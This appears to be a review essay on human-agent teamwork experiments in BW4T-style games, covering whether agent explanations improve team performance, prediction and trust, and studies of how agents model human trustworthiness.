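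The researchers counted each time one player's action made a later action by the other possible, such as when a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up. They called this constructive if the onion ended up in a finished soup and the players weren't just passing it back and forth. Neither player could make soup alone in one kitchen, while in the other either of them could, but passing onions across the counter was more efficient.

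In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the agents missed 70% to 98% of the opportunities that people created for them, depending on the training method. Where cooperation was necessary, they missed about 37% to 41%. The score correlated strongly with constructive interdependence in the kitchen that required cooperation (r = 0.81) and weakly in the other (r = 0.19).

The first correlation is almost guaranteed, since the players can't make soup there without passing things to each other. The figures for missed opportunities may also be too high, because any onion left on the counter could count as an invitation, even if the person only wanted to put it down. But the weak correlation is relevant to BW4T, where cooperation is also optional. A BW4T team might coordinate badly and still finish in a normal time, which would fit the 2012 results.

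Biswas and colleagues then retrained agents with three of the methods, adding a reward for constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more during training, but their task scores stayed about the same.

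## Whether explanations improve performance and trust

People can know what an agent is doing without knowing why. Harbers and colleagues argued in 2012 that agents should explain themselves, for two reasons. First, someone who knows the purpose of an agent's action can predict what it will do next and plan around it. Second, people trust an agent more when they can follow its reasoning, and that trust makes them more likely to act on what it tells them. Both effects should help the team coordinate better and finish sooner.

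Harbers and colleagues think agents need to explain themselves more than people do. If your teammate is human, you already know roughly how much they can remember and how fast they work. Agents differ from each other much more, so you can assume less about a new one.

The right kind of explanation depends on the agent's role. A program that gives expert advice can list the rules it applied, but people understand a teammate through its beliefs and goals. The experiment's GOAL agent could give this second kind of explanation by reporting the goal behind each action.

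### The same message with a purpose

In both versions of the experiment, the agent reported what it saw and what it did, with messages such as "I am going to Room B3". In one version it also gave the purpose, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". It sent messages equally often in both, but the ones with explanations were longer. The researchers switched the explanations on and off without changing the agent's program, so it played the same way each time.

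Sixteen people each played one game with explanations and one without, in alternating order. The team had to deliver six blocks of different colours. The researchers warned the players that the agent might search in the wrong places or ignore their messages, but promised that it wouldn't lie.

Teams took almost the same time on average with the explanations (596 seconds) as without them (593 seconds, p = 0.95). But with only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Given how much the times varied, the true difference could be around 80 seconds in either direction, or 13% of a game.

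The players did feel better informed. They rated "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" at 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without (p = 0.030). This was the only significant result among four questions about understanding. If explanations had no effect and the four answers were independent, at least one result this strong would still occur about 11% of the time. But other answers also suggest that explanations helped: 15 of the 16 players said the explaining agent gave the right amount of information, while 10 said the agent that didn't explain itself gave too little.

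The explanations added the agent's reasons, yet players felt they understood those reasons only slightly better with them (5.9 against 5.7). Perhaps the explanations helped mainly by naming a colour, since without them a player learned which colour the agent was looking for only when it reported picking up the block. If so, the explanations worked much like a goal message between agents that includes the colour.

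The players also rated how well their team had done, and with explanations these ratings correlated negatively with actual performance (R = −0.55). Harbers and colleagues took this to mean that people judged their team badly. However, they measured performance by finishing time, where lower is better. If they used the times themselves in the calculation, the negative correlation means that people in faster teams gave higher ratings, so they judged rather well. They don't specify whether they did this, but it seems more likely, because it is hard to see why people in slow teams would think they had done especially well.

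Explanations were expected to improve trust as well as performance, but the experiment did not measure trust. Harbers and colleagues planned to measure it in later work.

### Why the times were the same

Harbers and colleagues suggest five reasons why the explanations didn't save time:

- Players may have lost as much time reading the explanations as they gained from them. At some moments a player has to enter a room, pick up a block and report it all at once.
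- Several players assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate. They were right, so they had nothing to correct.
- There was a lot of noise. Some players mixed up yellow and light green, some changed strategy between games, and finding a block quickly takes luck.
- The task may be so simple that players could work out the agent's reasons from its actions.
- The agent only ever gave its immediate goal and never described its strategy.

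The second and fourth reasons seem the most convincing. An explanation can only change what you do if you would otherwise have guessed wrong, and this agent was cooperative and easy to understand. Harbers and colleagues proposed trying a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, to see whether explanations help people adapt to its weaknesses. The noise is also a problem, but it would only hide an effect, and there is no sign of one in the two averages.

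A student experiment supports the idea that the task is too easy. In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, a bachelor's project at Delft, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) paused a BW4T game at certain moments and asked 27 participants what the agent would do next. They answered correctly 89% of the time whether the agent explained its actions or only announced them, and 82% of the time when it only reported what it had found. Some predicted correctly before the agent had sent any information. The paper gives an impossible p-value of 1.31 for these differences, but the test statistic implies about 0.87, which is far from significant.

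The teams with the explaining agent were also the slowest, taking 920 ticks of the simulation's clock against 734 to 766 for the others. Nagy and colleagues suspect that people needed the extra time to read. That fits the first reason on the list, but the difference is weak evidence because times varied widely within each group of six or seven people.

### Agents with different skills

Explanations should be more useful when people can't easily guess what an agent can do. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Afraid I Can’t Do That, Dave*, tested this with two simulated tasks of their own rather than BW4T. In one, a team repaired damage on a naval ship, and in the other it rescued people from collapsed buildings. Each person worked with two agents that had different skills, and team members could ask each other to take over a job.

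An agent that refuses your request to repair a radar may be bad at repairing radars, too far away or too busy, or it may think you would do the job better. If it doesn't tell you why it refused, you learn little about when to ask it again. In half of the games, the agents explained why they made, accepted or declined such requests.

The researchers first tested how much swapping jobs helped teams of five agents that knew each other's skills perfectly. Agents that took skill into account finished the easier ship scenario in 1,468 time units on average, against 2,742 for agents that never swapped. So a team can gain a lot from knowing who is good at what, at least if it can act on that knowledge without mistakes.

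The main experiment had 44 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 36. After working with explaining agents, people were better at predicting which requests an agent would make or accept, averaging 0.74 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect (p = 0.030). They also gave more valid reasons for the agents' behaviour and mentioned workload about twice as often. But they were no better at choosing the best agent for a job or the best job for an agent. Participants could watch the agents work throughout, so perhaps they could learn to make these choices by watching and needed explanations mainly to predict and explain the agents' behaviour.

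Schadd and colleagues conclude that this better understanding did not improve the team's performance. But the only performance results they report are questionnaire ratings of how smoothly the team worked together and how much mental effort the task took. They don't report whether the teams finished sooner. The ratings of smoothness didn't differ significantly, and the text and the table are inconsistent on whether explanations reduced mental effort. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that explanations help people predict agents, but it doesn't establish whether they help a team get its work done.

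### Reporting compared with explaining

In the most informative experiment on trust, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, put 72 people in a search-and-rescue game in 2022. By the researchers' own account it resembles BW4T, with injured people and animals in place of blocks. Each participant worked with one of four versions of a robot:

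- The silent robot spoke only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot reported what it did and found, as in "Moving to" a certain area.
- The explaining robot added reasons, such as that this was the closest area nobody had searched.
- The adaptive robot gave most explanations only once and sent fewer messages when time was short.

Everyone played two rounds. In one, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and their own drop zone, so they hardly needed each other. In the other, they shared one drop zone and one sequence of eight victims, and the robot needed help because it couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured girls from boys.

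People trusted the silent robot far less than the other three, so keeping people informed mattered for trust. But they didn't trust the explaining robot any more than the transparent one, or feel they understood it significantly better.

Explanations may have had more effect on what people knew. Verhagen and colleagues paused each round twice and asked questions such as where the robot was and which victims it had found. This tests opacity better than a questionnaire at the end. In the round with the shared sequence, people answered 71% of the questions correctly with the explaining robot, 59% with the transparent one and 56% with the silent one. Only the difference between the explaining and silent robots was significant.

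People found a victim and left the rescue to the explaining robot more often than to the silent one, possibly because they knew whom the explaining robot was coming to fetch. Again, the explaining and transparent robots didn't differ significantly.

None of this had a significant effect on the team's performance, a score that combined speed, correct order and the number of victims rescued. This may be because the effect was too small to detect. In the shared round, each extra percentage point of correct answers was associated with 0.27 more points of performance. Even if explanations do add the 12 percentage points of correct answers that separate the explaining and transparent robots, we would expect performance to rise by only roughly 3 points, which would be hard to detect with 18 people per robot.

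Trust did not significantly predict performance, but knowing what the robot was doing, having a lower workload and sending the robot more messages did. If this holds elsewhere, the 2012 argument's claim about prediction looks stronger than its claim about trust.

Trust and performance were both lower in the shared round. The robot was also less capable in that round and the task was harder, so the result does not show that interdependence itself damages trust. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the robot's lower capability may have reduced trust, and add that people may judge a teammate more strictly when they depend on it.

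### Trust that the agent deserves

Trust in an agent is warranted when it matches what the agent can and will do. If you trust an agent that makes mistakes, you may fail to check its work, and if you distrust a reliable one, you waste time doing its job yourself. A questionnaire about how much people trust an agent can't show by itself whether that trust is warranted.

Another bachelor's project at Delft illustrates the difference. Nawar, Verhagen and colleagues, in *Sharing human mental model with an AI agent to achieve team effectiveness*, had 24 people play a version of BW4T, six in each of four groups. The person and the agent shared nothing, only what they had found, only their intentions, or both. These were the results:

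| What they shared | Trust in the agent (out of 5) | Time to finish (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.90 | 1,904 |
| Findings only | 3.06 | 1,372 |
| Intentions only | 4.15 | 1,185 |
| Both | 3.85 | 1,165 |

People trusted the silent agent about as much as the one that shared everything, although teams with the silent agent took 63% longer. Nawar and colleagues note that the silent agent usually finished the game itself while its partner had no idea what it was doing. People therefore had reason to trust it to deliver blocks, but that trust didn't help them decide when to leave a block to it. They put the least trust in the agent that shared only its findings, perhaps because it delivered blocks without telling anyone and left people searching for colours the team no longer needed.

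This conflicts with Verhagen and colleagues' study, in which people had low trust in the silent robot. That study deserves more weight because it had three times as many people per group. The agents also differed, since the silent robot moved more slowly than the person and did little to show it was useful.

To test whether explanations produce warranted trust, researchers would need an agent that is sometimes wrong, so they could check whether people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The agents in the experiments above had limits, but the researchers didn't compare how people treated good and bad advice. Schadd and colleagues' results do give a small reason for caution, because people who had worked without explanations made worse predictions about the agents than those who had received them, yet were about as sure of their answers.

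### When the agent judges the person

The agent can also trust the person. An agent that knows whether you are likely to fetch the red block can decide whether to fetch it itself.

A third bachelor's project, *The Influence of Information Sharing on the Predictability of the Human* (van der Kruk, Jorge and colleagues, 2021), studied how predictable 20 participants were to a BW4T agent. The agent assigned a probability to each action the person took. Without messages, it gave every available action the same probability, and a message that revealed the person's action raised that action's probability to 1.

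Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of guessing the whole game correctly. That chance averaged 0.43 when people announced their intentions and 0.006 when they only reported what they were doing or had found. Both kinds of message could have made a person fully predictable, but reports had to arrive while the action was under way, and people often didn't send them in time. Van der Kruk and colleagues did not measure trust, and the agent didn't use the probabilities to plan.

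Centeio Jorge's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), examines how an agent should decide whether to trust its human teammate. Jonker, one of the designers of BW4T, co-supervised it. Centeio Jorge calls an agent's belief that a person is trustworthy "artificial trust" and divides it into beliefs about whether the person can do the task and whether they will do it.

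Centeio Jorge hoped to infer people's ability, goodwill and integrity from how they behaved in a game inspired by BW4T. In the game, 54 people collected supermarket products for two agents. They could also falsely report bringing a product, which earned them 10 points but lost the team 5. Their choices seemed to depend less on their relationship with the agent than on whether a task was worth the effort. So an agent can't infer that someone is unhelpful just because they skip a task.

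One solution is to ask people what they are willing to do. In a second experiment, 72 people worked with two simulated rescue robots. One divided the tasks according to what the person preferred, and the other divided the effort equally. Of those who answered, 56% preferred the first robot and 25% the second, but they trusted both about equally. Most ranked getting the job done above their own preferences, and many said preferences should matter more when less is at stake.

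Centeio Jorge leaves open how people would react if an agent told them that it didn't trust them. *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, a Delft student thesis by Guan, addresses a similar question. In a study with 40 participants, Guan compared an agent that explained its behaviour by how much it trusted the person with one that only described its behaviour. Neither people's trust in the agent nor the team's performance differed significantly between the two. However, people who were more satisfied with the explanations trusted the agent more. Guan takes this as a sign that good explanations build trust, but it could equally be that people who already trust an agent are happier with whatever it tells them.

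### Hindriks's work with rescue teams

In 2010 Hindriks co-wrote a study of self-explaining agents with Harbers and others. Nagy and colleagues cite it for the finding that people prefer explanations that convey what an agent intends. Hindriks later worked on TRADR, a European project on teams of people and robots that respond to disasters.

For such teams, Bagosi, Hindriks and Neerincx proposed a design in 2016 in which every rescuer and every robot has a supporting agent. The system shows people information according to their role, so a team leader and a robot operator don't have to read the same messages. That could reduce the reading that may have slowed players in the BW4T experiments. But the proposal didn't compare rescue teams with and without the system, so it doesn't show how much time the filtering would save or how often it would hide something a rescuer needed to know.
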